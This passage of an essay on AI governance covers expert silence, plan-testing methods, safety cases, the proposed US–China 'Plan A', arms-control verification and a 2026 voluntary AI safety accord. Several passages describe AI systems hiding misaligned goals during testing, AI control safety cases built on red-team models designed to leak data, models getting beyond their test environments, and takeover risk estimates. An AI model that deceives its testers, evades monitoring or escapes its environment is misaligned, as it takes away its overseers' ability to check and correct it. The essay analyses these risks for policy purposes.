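
None of this proves that the policies blocked a halt. A halt had little support among governments in 2023, so the policies could not have reduced its chances by much. They could have done more damage to the prospects of moderately strict regulation, which was more realistic. California's governor vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a narrower one in 2025. Companies had lobbied hard against the first bill, but nobody knows whether their voluntary policies made the veto easier.

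Companies' scaling policies left behind some useful laws, but the ozone treaties suggest that they lacked a mechanism to push companies towards stronger plans. Under the Montreal Protocol, a majority could tighten the limits for everyone, and a country that left faced trade restrictions. A company can rewrite its scaling policy alone, in either direction, and loses only some trust if it makes the policy weaker.

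### Why doubters stay silent

In the carbon tax experiments, telling people in one sentence how little the nudge would do was enough to restore support for the tax. In politics, somebody has to tell people about a plan's weaknesses, and those who know them best often have reasons to keep quiet. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. He argued that the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many participants, because citizens had hidden their opposition from the government and from each other.

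Small differences in courage can decide whether such opposition becomes visible. Imagine ten experts who all privately think a plan is useless. The first will say so whatever happens, the second will if one other person has, the third if two others have, and so on. Once the first speaks, the second does too, and soon all ten have spoken. Now suppose the second expert needs two others to go first. The first then speaks alone, and an outsider would conclude that the plan has one eccentric critic, although all ten experts still think it is useless.

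Experts in AI safety have particular reasons to stay silent. One participant in the 2023 dialogue said that most people in the field already worked for AI companies, and feared that so many careers would soon depend on good relations with these companies that nobody could withdraw support. Campaigners outside the companies also hold back. In 2026 the head of a think tank described a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society organisations, most of which had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI. The organisations worried that officials would dismiss a document if it named a risk the officials did not believe in, so they named no risks, and the think tank declined to sign.

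That may have been a sensible way to get a first meeting. But if every organisation does the same, officials will hear from many experts and never learn what those experts are worried about. Some people who say nothing about a halt are against one, so silence doesn't prove that someone privately supports it.

People speak up more easily when they can do it together. In the example, somebody could collect signatures in confidence and promise to publish them only if at least three people signed. The first three experts would then sign, since each would have at least two co-signers, and the remaining seven would follow. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Few of them had said so as bluntly on their own. But the statement proposed no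 policy, so it could be signed both by people who wanted to halt AI development and by people who wanted to continue it.

One suggestion in the 2023 dialogue is that people inside companies write down in advance what would make them resign in public, and perhaps share it with colleagues they trust. Otherwise they may accept one small disappointment after another, each time telling themselves they will have more influence if they stay. A written condition also makes it harder to adjust their standards afterwards.

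Publishing what people privately think will not by itself persuade those who disagree. University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change* describes a study in which people who had underestimated public support for climate action saw evidence of how widespread it was. They corrected their estimates and still remembered two weeks later, but their own views on climate policy did not change. Revealing private opinions is therefore most likely to help where many people already doubt a plan but each thinks hardly anyone else does.

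## Testing a plan before adopting it

People who doubt a plan are more likely to speak up if somebody asks them a specific question about it. Four questions are useful before anyone signs:

1. If every party did everything in the plan, would they reach the goal?
2. Who would have to act against their own interest, and why would they?
3. What happens if one major party stays out?
4. What would the parties observe if the plan were failing, and how soon?

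A plan that fails the first question is insufficient, and one that fails the second will probably go unkept.

Suppose ten companies sell made-to-order DNA and propose to screen every order for sequences from dangerous viruses. If a buyer can order a virus in pieces too short for the software to recognise, the danger will remain even if every company complies. Each company would also need a reason to take part, such as a law against selling unscreened DNA, because screening costs money and might drive impatient customers to a rival that skipped it.

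If one of the ten companies stays out, a buyer who picks one at random still has a 90% chance of being screened. But a buyer who tries five has a 50% chance of finding the one that doesn't screen, and a buyer who tries all ten will find it. The plan would stop careless buyers more often than determined ones.

The companies could let researchers place disguised test orders to find out early whether screening works. Without these tests, the first sign of failure might be an outbreak. If the software misses 10% of dangerous sequences, 20 test orders have an 88% chance of revealing at least one miss.

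### Checklists, scenarios and premortems

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, has published criteria that overlap with these questions. The four it considers essential are that a plan should be sufficient, consist of actions rather than hoped-for events, be feasible, and cover every action needed in every country until the world is safe. Its five optional criteria include robustness when parts of the plan fail and evidence that would show whether the plan is working.

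BlueDot's feasibility test generally excludes plans that require anyone to act significantly against their own interests. Applied strictly, that would rule out most deep agreements. Tanker owners did not want to pay for separate ballast tanks, but installing them became in their interest once ports could detain ships that lacked them. It is better to ask why a party would act against its interest, since a plan can give it a reason to. Robustness and early evidence also seem too important to be optional when the risk is existential.

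The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers a test it calls scenario scrutiny, in which a proposal's author tries to write a detailed, plausible story of how it succeeds. Its *AI 2040* argues that most AI policy proposals fail this test. Gaps in a plan are harder to hide in a story than on a checklist, because an author who writes that two rivals sign a treaty in 2029 has to explain who proposed it and why the other side accepted.

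Detail can also mislead, because readers often find a detailed story more convincing even though each added event makes the whole story less likely. The AI policy researcher Séb Krier made a similar objection to the group's work. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group agreed that events would never unfold exactly as it had described.

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem in a 2007 article for *Harvard Business Review*. Before a team commits to a plan, the leader asks everyone to imagine that it has failed completely. Each person writes down reasons for the failure, the team discusses them, and the planners revise the plan. Because the task is to find flaws, a junior member risks less by mentioning one.

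The evidence for premortems is weaker than their reputation suggests. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. This claim is based on an experiment that Deborah Mitchell and two colleagues published in 1989, in which people gave more explanations for an event when they were told it had definitely happened. The experiment did not test whether the explanations were correct.

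In 2010, Klein and two colleagues published a study in which 178 people assessed a plan for a flu epidemic. Premortems reduced people's confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it did. Lower confidence is useful if planners tend to be overconfident, but it doesn't show that their revised plans work better. A premortem also doesn't oblige anyone to act on the problems it reveals. Jim Woodle lost his job after warning Alyeska's president about the company's spill response.

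### How a safety case became paperwork

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to operate a dangerous system. They make a claim, support it with an argument and provide evidence for each step. For example, an oil company might claim that a gas fire on its platform would not reach the living quarters. It could argue that sensors would detect a leak within seconds, valves would then cut off the gas, and the walls would withstand any remaining fire. The company would support each step with test records, and a regulator could challenge any step. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

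The Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, also had a safety case. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped into a bay that contained a very hot air duct. The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had produced the safety case between 2001 and 2005, and it should have identified this danger.

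Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated for the government and concluded in the Nimrod Review (2009) that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. BAE Systems had considered the bay but badly underestimated the risk of fire there. It had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified while giving the ministry the impression that the work was finished. The ministry's project team had given the task to a relatively junior person with too little supervision. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading BAE Systems' reports.

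If three reviewers each have a 50% chance of noticing a flaw and work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 87.5%. If two of them trust the first reviewer instead of checking for themselves, the chance is only 50%, even though all three sign off on the plan.

Haddon-Cave traced much of the carelessness to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had been flying for 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe treated the safety case as a form to fill in. He recommended an independent authority for military airworthiness, which the ministry set up in 2010. He also wanted safety cases to be renamed "risk cases" and to be short, easy to understand and, where possible, written by the organisation's own staff. People are more likely to read a short document before signing it, though a new name alone won't make them read it.

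### Safety cases for AI

Test records for a valve are informative partly because a valve can't change how it behaves when it is being tested. In an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, warned that an AI system with the wrong goals might realise that they were wrong and hide them until it no longer needed to. Good behaviour in tests would then be poor evidence that the system was safe.

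Some researchers therefore try to show that a model could not cause a disaster even if it tried to, an approach known as AI control. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, applies this approach to an AI agent that a company uses internally and that might leak secret information. A team of attackers designs a model to leak data, and the company measures how well its safeguards stop the leaks. The company must then argue that the attackers were at least as capable as the real agent, and that the safeguards will work as well in practice as in the tests. The first argument becomes harder to make as models become more capable than the people testing them.

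Companies may also not have enough time. In January 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that they were unlikely to produce safety cases that gave high assurance if very powerful AI arrived within a few years. An incomplete safety case can still be useful if it shows which evidence is missing. But if a company needs a safety case to release a product, its staff have the same incentive as the people who filled in the Nimrod's.

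### What Plan A proposes

In July 2026, Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2040*, a proposal that relies on safety cases of this kind. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China jointly regulate the most advanced AI under an agreement called Plan A. The agreement is meant to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people in every way, until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend Plan A but do not predict that it will happen.

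In outline, the agreement works as follows:

1. In 2029 the two governments agree to avoid a race. Countries declare their computing facilities and temporarily stop training new models, as hardlyworking1's *Executive summary* explains.
2. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect.
3. Training resumes in 2030 under "total research transparency". Companies publish how they train their models, so that every government can see what the others' companies are doing. The two governments raise a shared limit on the models' abilities in step.
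4. Each country puts its data centres where the other could destroy them if it cheated.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that matches the best human experts. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan's text, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the safety case for the fifth step depends on control. The connections out of the data centres would be so slow that stealing a model would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. Nobody expects these measures to contain a superintelligence, so the countries would pause before building one.

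Alexander also explains that, by rule, America makes only good choices in the story while every other country follows its own interests. The authors therefore had to explain why China would accept the agreement, but they could assume that Washington would propose it. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a stress test cannot assume the political change the policy depends on. The authors do not claim that this change is likely, and Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%.

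### Would the United States and China both want it?

The plan's proponents expect China to agree because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Friedman replies that the concessions that would attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. An agreement that preserved America's lead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspections would not make the terms more attractive to China, since they only show whether a country is keeping its promises.

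The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China will think it is losing. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and lists many industries in which China is ahead, including batteries, robots and electricity generation. One of the plan's authors replied that if China were catching up, it would want the agreement less, but the United States would want it more.

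That answer works only if the two countries agree about who is catching up. Suppose cooperation would produce benefits worth 100 for them to divide. If the United States expects 60 from a race and China expects 25, any division that gives the Americans between 60 and 75 suits both. If China becomes more confident and expects 45, together they want at least 105, and no division satisfies both. If the Americans share China's view and lower their own expectation to 40, a deal becomes possible again, on terms more favourable to China. Two governments that are each confident of winning may therefore be unable to reach a deal, even if both fear the race.

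Several other parties would have to act against their interests. In *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works on such oversight at METR, calls full transparency "a very tall order" because it would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property at some of the world's most powerful companies. She expects a more limited system built on outside audits. Friedman adds that a president could not impose the plan alone, since Congress, the courts and the owners of the data centres all have a say. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and others in the chip supply chain would also want something in return.

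Kokotajlo has since come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow China. On this view, the plan would slow China even if it refused to join at first. The effect would be weaker if China can advance without American research.

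### Who decides what research is allowed?

*AI 2040* gives an example of how China and the United States would settle a dispute. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning while people use them. Such models would be very profitable, but the safety cases depend on studying a model before its release, and they would no longer hold if it gained new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators are content, but American regulators are alarmed. The two presidents bargain, threaten each other and shout, and eventually agree to a ban.

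*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is incomplete. The plan explains in detail how the countries could see each other's research and destroy each other's computers, but it sets out no procedure for resolving disagreements before either country resorts to such an attack. Members of the World Trade Organization, by contrast, accept a procedure for settling disputes so that the outcome does not depend only on who is stronger. The critic suspects the omission is deliberate, because any tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing.

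The author who replied said the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The author thought transparency followed by case-by-case bargaining would still be much better than a secret race. That may be true, but governments might still refuse to sign without knowing how disputes would end, as the critic feared.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a rival draft, deals with more of the question in advance. It proposes a coalition led by the same two countries that would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous research, while keeping today's safe uses available. Officials would still have to decide which research counts as dangerous, but the default would be a halt instead of permission to continue.

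Publishing research can itself create danger. In a discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that someone would probably find a way to produce superintelligence efficiently on modest hardware, in which case inspecting large data centres would not be enough. The reader wanted governments to restrict the spread of such knowledge and to place Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know the method and could each use it in secret. The two disagree mainly about how much future progress will depend on huge numbers of chips, which nobody can yet settle.

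Other critics worry about surveillance, because governments that can inspect AI data centres could read almost anything if most business and political work eventually passes through AI. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, Plan A would limit the most private class of use to the equivalent of 100,000 H100 AI chips, compared with 100 billion for use without such privacy. The author replied that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that governments could abuse AI at least as easily under most alternatives.

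### What happens if the agreement collapses?

According to Friedman, the plan's own analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. Either outcome is likely enough that the plan has to be able to survive it.

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that Plan A could leave the world worse off than having no agreement. Plan A slows improvements in software but lets the number of chips grow. Davidson estimates that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. If the agreement then broke down, AI systems could use all of it to improve each other, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. Davidson uses Plan A's estimate that ten times the computing power makes an explosion about five times faster.

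Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, gives a slightly different central estimate of six, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 3.5 and 8. Small differences in this number matter a great deal over several tenfold increases. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take:

| Speed-up from ten times the computing power | If the agreement fails in 2033 | If it fails in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
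| 3.5 times | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 times | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 8 times | 6 days | 2 hours |

Nobody has observed such an explosion, and a rate that holds for one tenfold increase may not hold for four. But even if the slowest figures are right, governments would have little time to respond.

The plan's safeguard is its fourth step, called mutually assured compute destruction. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada. Their chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other side. If one country cheated, the other could destroy the cheater's data centres, which would return both to roughly where they started.

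Davidson doubts that a government would detect a rival's cheating quickly enough, or that it could destroy the rival's data centres before the rival defended them. He worries most that it would choose not to attack. A country that catches its rival cheating on Plan A might hold back for the same reason nuclear powers do, which is that the rival would strike back. It would lose its own data centres, and in later years its chip factories and robots too. If acting meant a certain loss of 60 and letting the race continue risked a loss of 100, a government would act only if it thought the chance of the larger loss was above 60%. *Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can detect missiles, but experts might argue for weeks over whether an AI project had become dangerous.

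One of Davidson's suggestions is to let highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically. This would remove the hesitation, but it would make false alarms, which Friedman already considers a danger, much more harmful.

Davidson's main alternative is to stop making more chips and let software improve slowly. If the agreement failed, there would be less computing power to misuse. Governments could also add chips later, but would struggle to destroy valuable ones that already existed. The drawback is that researchers might have to rely on models whose reasoning people cannot read. Larsen accepts that a version of Plan A could limit computing power in this way and says it might be easier to enforce. Davidson remains sympathetic to Plan A and is unsure which version is safer.

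Whether the danger of collapse outweighs the benefit of an agreement depends on how bad things would be without one. In October 2025, Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the leading company did little about the problem beyond supporting a small group of concerned staff, and about 7% under a strong international agreement that allowed perhaps ten years of slower progress. These figures were his personal judgement, and he later revised them. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even with Plan A.

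Suppose the risk is 45% without an agreement and 7% if the agreement lasts, and the agreement has a 48% chance of collapsing. Signing then reduces the overall risk unless a collapse would push the risk above about 86%, since 0.52 × 7 + 0.48 × 86 is about 45. Now suppose the risk is 10% without an agreement and 2% if it lasts, with the same chance of collapse. Signing then increases the overall risk if a collapse would push the risk above about 19%. A faster race could more plausibly raise the risk from 10% to 19% than from 45% to 86%, so people who already think the present course is very dangerous have less reason to fear a collapse. Years of extra safety research might also offset some of the added speed.

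Governments can learn something about Plan A's prospects well before 2029, because the plan depends on equipment for monitoring data centre activity, which Alexander thinks would take one or two years to develop. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reported in December that the tools were not ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, a small sum for either government. If either endorsed the plan but paid for none of this work, that would be an early sign that it did not intend to carry the plan out.

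## Inspection, audits and penalties after adoption

The parties may not keep to a plan that passed every test before they signed it if nobody checks on them afterwards or penalizes them for breaking it. Verification means gathering evidence, independently of a party, on whether it does what it promised. Enforcement means penalizing a party that breaks its promise. Two Cold War treaties show how much depends on where inspectors may go. One had no inspectors, and the other sent them only to places the host government had listed.

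### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members, now nearly 190 states, to develop, produce or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The treaty does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the Council's five permanent members, which included the Soviet Union when the treaty took effect, can veto an investigation.

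Around the time the convention opened to new members, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines. It became the centre of a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected otherwise but had no right to inspect the site.

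Insiders revealed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. In 1994, the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

The convention would have ended the Soviet biological weapons programme if the Soviet Union had complied, so the failure was in implementation. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, so it lost little by signing. The Soviet government had a great deal to lose by complying and almost no chance of being caught if it cheated.

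### Why the verification protocol failed

In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare the sites most useful for making weapons, such as vaccine plants and high-security laboratories. Inspectors would visit some of them at random, and a state could also request an investigation of a suspected breach.

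The United States rejected the draft that July. It argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would risk exposing secrets from its biological defence work and its drug companies. In December it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the members suspended their conference for a year. Other governments had also made agreement harder. Some developing countries wanted fewer controls on exports of biological equipment, and Russia wanted definitions and quantity limits that critics thought a cheat could exploit.

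The American objection was partly right. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same tanks, and staff can sterilise them before an inspection. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because they can weigh the material, and they treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. Bacteria have no such minimum because a few can grow into a large stock.

UN inspectors caught a biological weapons programme in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. They found that Iraq had imported many tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological weapons agents. But the inspectors had unusually strong powers because the Security Council had imposed the inspections on a defeated country. Few governments would agree to such inspections voluntarily.

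Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision, and by the end of 2025 it had not agreed on a verification system. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention using AI. As of 2026, the convention still has no inspectors, and its next review conference is due by 2027.

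### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build any, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they do not divert nuclear material. These checks are called safeguards. Before 1991, the agency concentrated on sites where governments had declared nuclear material.

Inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year and found all the material Iraq had declared there in place, most recently in November 1990. In other buildings on the site, which the inspectors did not visit, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. The agency could in theory request a special inspection, but it had never used this power to search for undeclared sites. After Iraq's defeat, inspectors with wider powers discovered a programme with thousands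 of staff and several secret facilities.

Some arithmetic shows why more visits of the old kind would not have helped. Suppose a country declares 100 sites and breaks the rules at 2 of them, and inspectors choose 10 sites at random. The chance that they miss the first of the two is 90/100, and the chance that they then miss the second is 89/99. They therefore miss both about 81% of the time and catch at least one breach about 19% of the time. More visits would raise that 19%, but if the country also has a secret site that is not on the list, no number of visits to listed sites would find it.

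| Declared sites inspected | Chance of catching a breach at a declared site | Chance of finding the secret site |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 0% |
| 30 | 51% | 0% |
| 69 | 91% | 0% |
| 100 | 100% | 0% |

If the breaches continue and inspectors draw a new random sample of 10 declared sites every year, they have a 65% chance of catching a breach within five years. This sampling will never find the secret site, and a government that knows this will put its forbidden work there.

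### What the Additional Protocol changed

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that a state can add to its existing safeguards. A state that accepts it must also tell the agency about its uranium mines, its relevant research, every building on its nuclear sites, and its production and export of certain equipment, such as parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can check these declarations against satellite images and trade records.

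Inspectors can also go to more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or within two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material, which are hard to remove completely. A state can cover sensitive equipment or restrict inspectors' movements to protect its secrets, but it must still let them answer the question that brought them there.

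Suppose this information narrows the search for the secret site to 20 places, one of which is the site. If inspectors are allowed to visit undeclared places and use five of their ten visits on these, they have a 25% chance of finding it. Their chance of catching a breach at a declared site falls to about 10%, but their chance of catching at least one breach rises from 19% to 32% with the same ten visits.

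The protocol is voluntary, however. More than 140 states have brought one into force, but Iran stopped applying its own in 2021. States can refuse for reasons other than cheating. Brazil, for example, has long declined to sign, partly to protect its enrichment technology.

Finding a breach does not end it either. In 1992, the agency's samples suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993, the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 to 2002, but the country tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Inspectors had given other governments years of warning, but those governments never found a penalty that deterred North Korea. Hoffman and colleagues' review of treaties also pointed to the importance of enforcement.

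### The White House accord of September 2026

AI companies have begun to accept a limited form of inspection. Their 2023 commitments to the White House included no penalties and gave no one the job of checking compliance. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, provides for checks but still has no penalties.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company should have four layers of controls and audits:

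1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to stop them from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team to make sure that the controls are "operating as intended" and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are operating as intended.
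4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of these people and see that the company deals with what they find.

The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later official statements list under its parent company, SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but it creates no legal duties itself. Mascellino connects the wording about hacking to a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got beyond their test environments.

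Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) notes that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. The administration's AI task force was sterner in October, when it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The warning may worry companies that want government contracts or favours, but they cannot tell which failures would be penalised or what the penalties would be.

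The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the task force met the companies and agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say which technical controls it will introduce, and when | 31 December 2026 |
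| Adopt minimum standards for its internal controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

None of these dates has passed, so it is too early to know whether the companies will keep their word. The dates do make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, because whether a company has an auditor on 31 December is a yes-or-no question. But most of the items describe activity, and the easiest ones to check are the least informative about risk. Stan notes that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The wording on the board committee is even weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that companies "will aim" to hold the meeting.

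### Critics and defenders of the accord

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also signed the accord but called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Basu describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's response to the recent failures. Trump has praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

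A defender can argue that six rivals have accepted the same four layers, that outside auditors may find problems the companies missed, and that the regular meetings may produce standards that Congress can later adopt. A careful company also has less to fear from spending money on controls if its competitors have promised to do the same.

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the pact leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The wording of the third layer supports this. An auditor has to assess whether the controls are operating as the company intends, so a company with weak controls that operate as intended could get a good report. The certifiers of Responsible Care had the same limited task, and their certificates made no discernible difference to chemical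 firms' emissions or accidents.

It is also unclear how much the accord changes. The News International notes that draft state and federal rules already included internal controls and outside audits, so companies may have been preparing for them anyway. Microsoft and Amazon, which build their own advanced models, have not signed the accord, and neither has any Chinese company.

Both sides could be right, because the accord may well lead companies to find and fix some faults and still not be enough to keep the most dangerous systems under control. It would be symbolic if its supporters presented it as enough. Amodei does not describe it that way, but Sacks comes closer to doing so.

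### What makes an auditor independent

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells audits of this kind. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) welcomed the accord but pointed out that it does not define who may conduct an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai's firm would benefit from stricter professional standards, but anyone can check that the accord lacks these definitions.

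Money is the most obvious threat to independence. Suppose a company pays its auditor $1 million a year and would normally keep the firm for another five years. If a harsh report has a 50% chance of ending the contract, writing one costs the auditor $2.5 million on average. If a soft report has a 10% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the auditor $10 million in fines and lost business, writing one costs only $1 million on average. An auditor who cares only about money will write the soft report without being asked. Paying the same fee whatever the result does not solve this, because the auditor still wants next year's fee.

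An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing these incentives can work. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and three colleagues studied 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and factories responded by polluting less.

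The researchers changed several things together, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered most. Measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether an AI company has its models under control. But the factory audits show that auditors will miss most violations when their clients choose and pay them.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that the same arrangement could turn AI audits into rubber stamps. They list other possible sources of money, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy and customers in high-risk fields. Insurers are attractive because they lose money when they underestimate a risk, although they would care less about a catastrophe too large to pay for. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular funding model, since there is little evidence on which works best, but they want progress on alternatives by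 the end of 2026. Some of them work for organisations that test AI models, so they know the problem well but also have an interest in how the industry solves it.

The market is so small that even ordinary safeguards are difficult to apply. In other professions, an auditor's independence comes into doubt when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its income. An auditor that worked only for the accord's six signatories, and earned the same amount from each, would get about 17% of its income from each. Many people who understand the most advanced models also own shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor should hold no direct stake in the company being audited, while other experts could help with part of the work if they disclose any stake they hold.

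Whoever sets the scope of an audit can decide much of the result in advance. Desai gives the example of a developer that hires a firm to check a narrow set of controls. The firm finds nothing wrong, and customers take its report as an endorsement of the whole system. If the firm also helped design those controls, it is assessing its own work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and methods, and to widen an audit when they find something unexpected. They also want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may do.

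An auditor that examines only the models a company presents is in the same position as the inspectors at Tuwaitha. It may test every declared model thoroughly and still miss one that the company uses internally and has not disclosed. Brundage and colleagues propose a check similar to the Additional Protocol's, in which auditors would determine whether the company has enough unaccounted-for computing power for an undisclosed training run. They grade audits on four levels, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. Current practice reaches the lowest level at best, and the top two are not yet feasible.

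Companies also control what the public learns. Evaluators usually work under confidential contracts that set what they may examine and publish, and they must stay on good terms with the developer to get access to its next model. An auditor that finds a serious fault may therefore be unable to disclose it, or may describe it more mildly. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version of the report and giving the full version to the board and sometimes to a regulator. A trusted outsider who has read the full version can add some assurance by saying whether the redactions are reasonable, as METR has done for one developer.

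### Laws with fines behind them

A government can require a company to let inspectors in and fine it if it refuses. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and restrict their sale. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

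The Commission has also endorsed a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must get independent evaluations of their most powerful models, but only if they can find qualified evaluators. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the code as of January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues. They must still obey the Act, but have to show their compliance another way.

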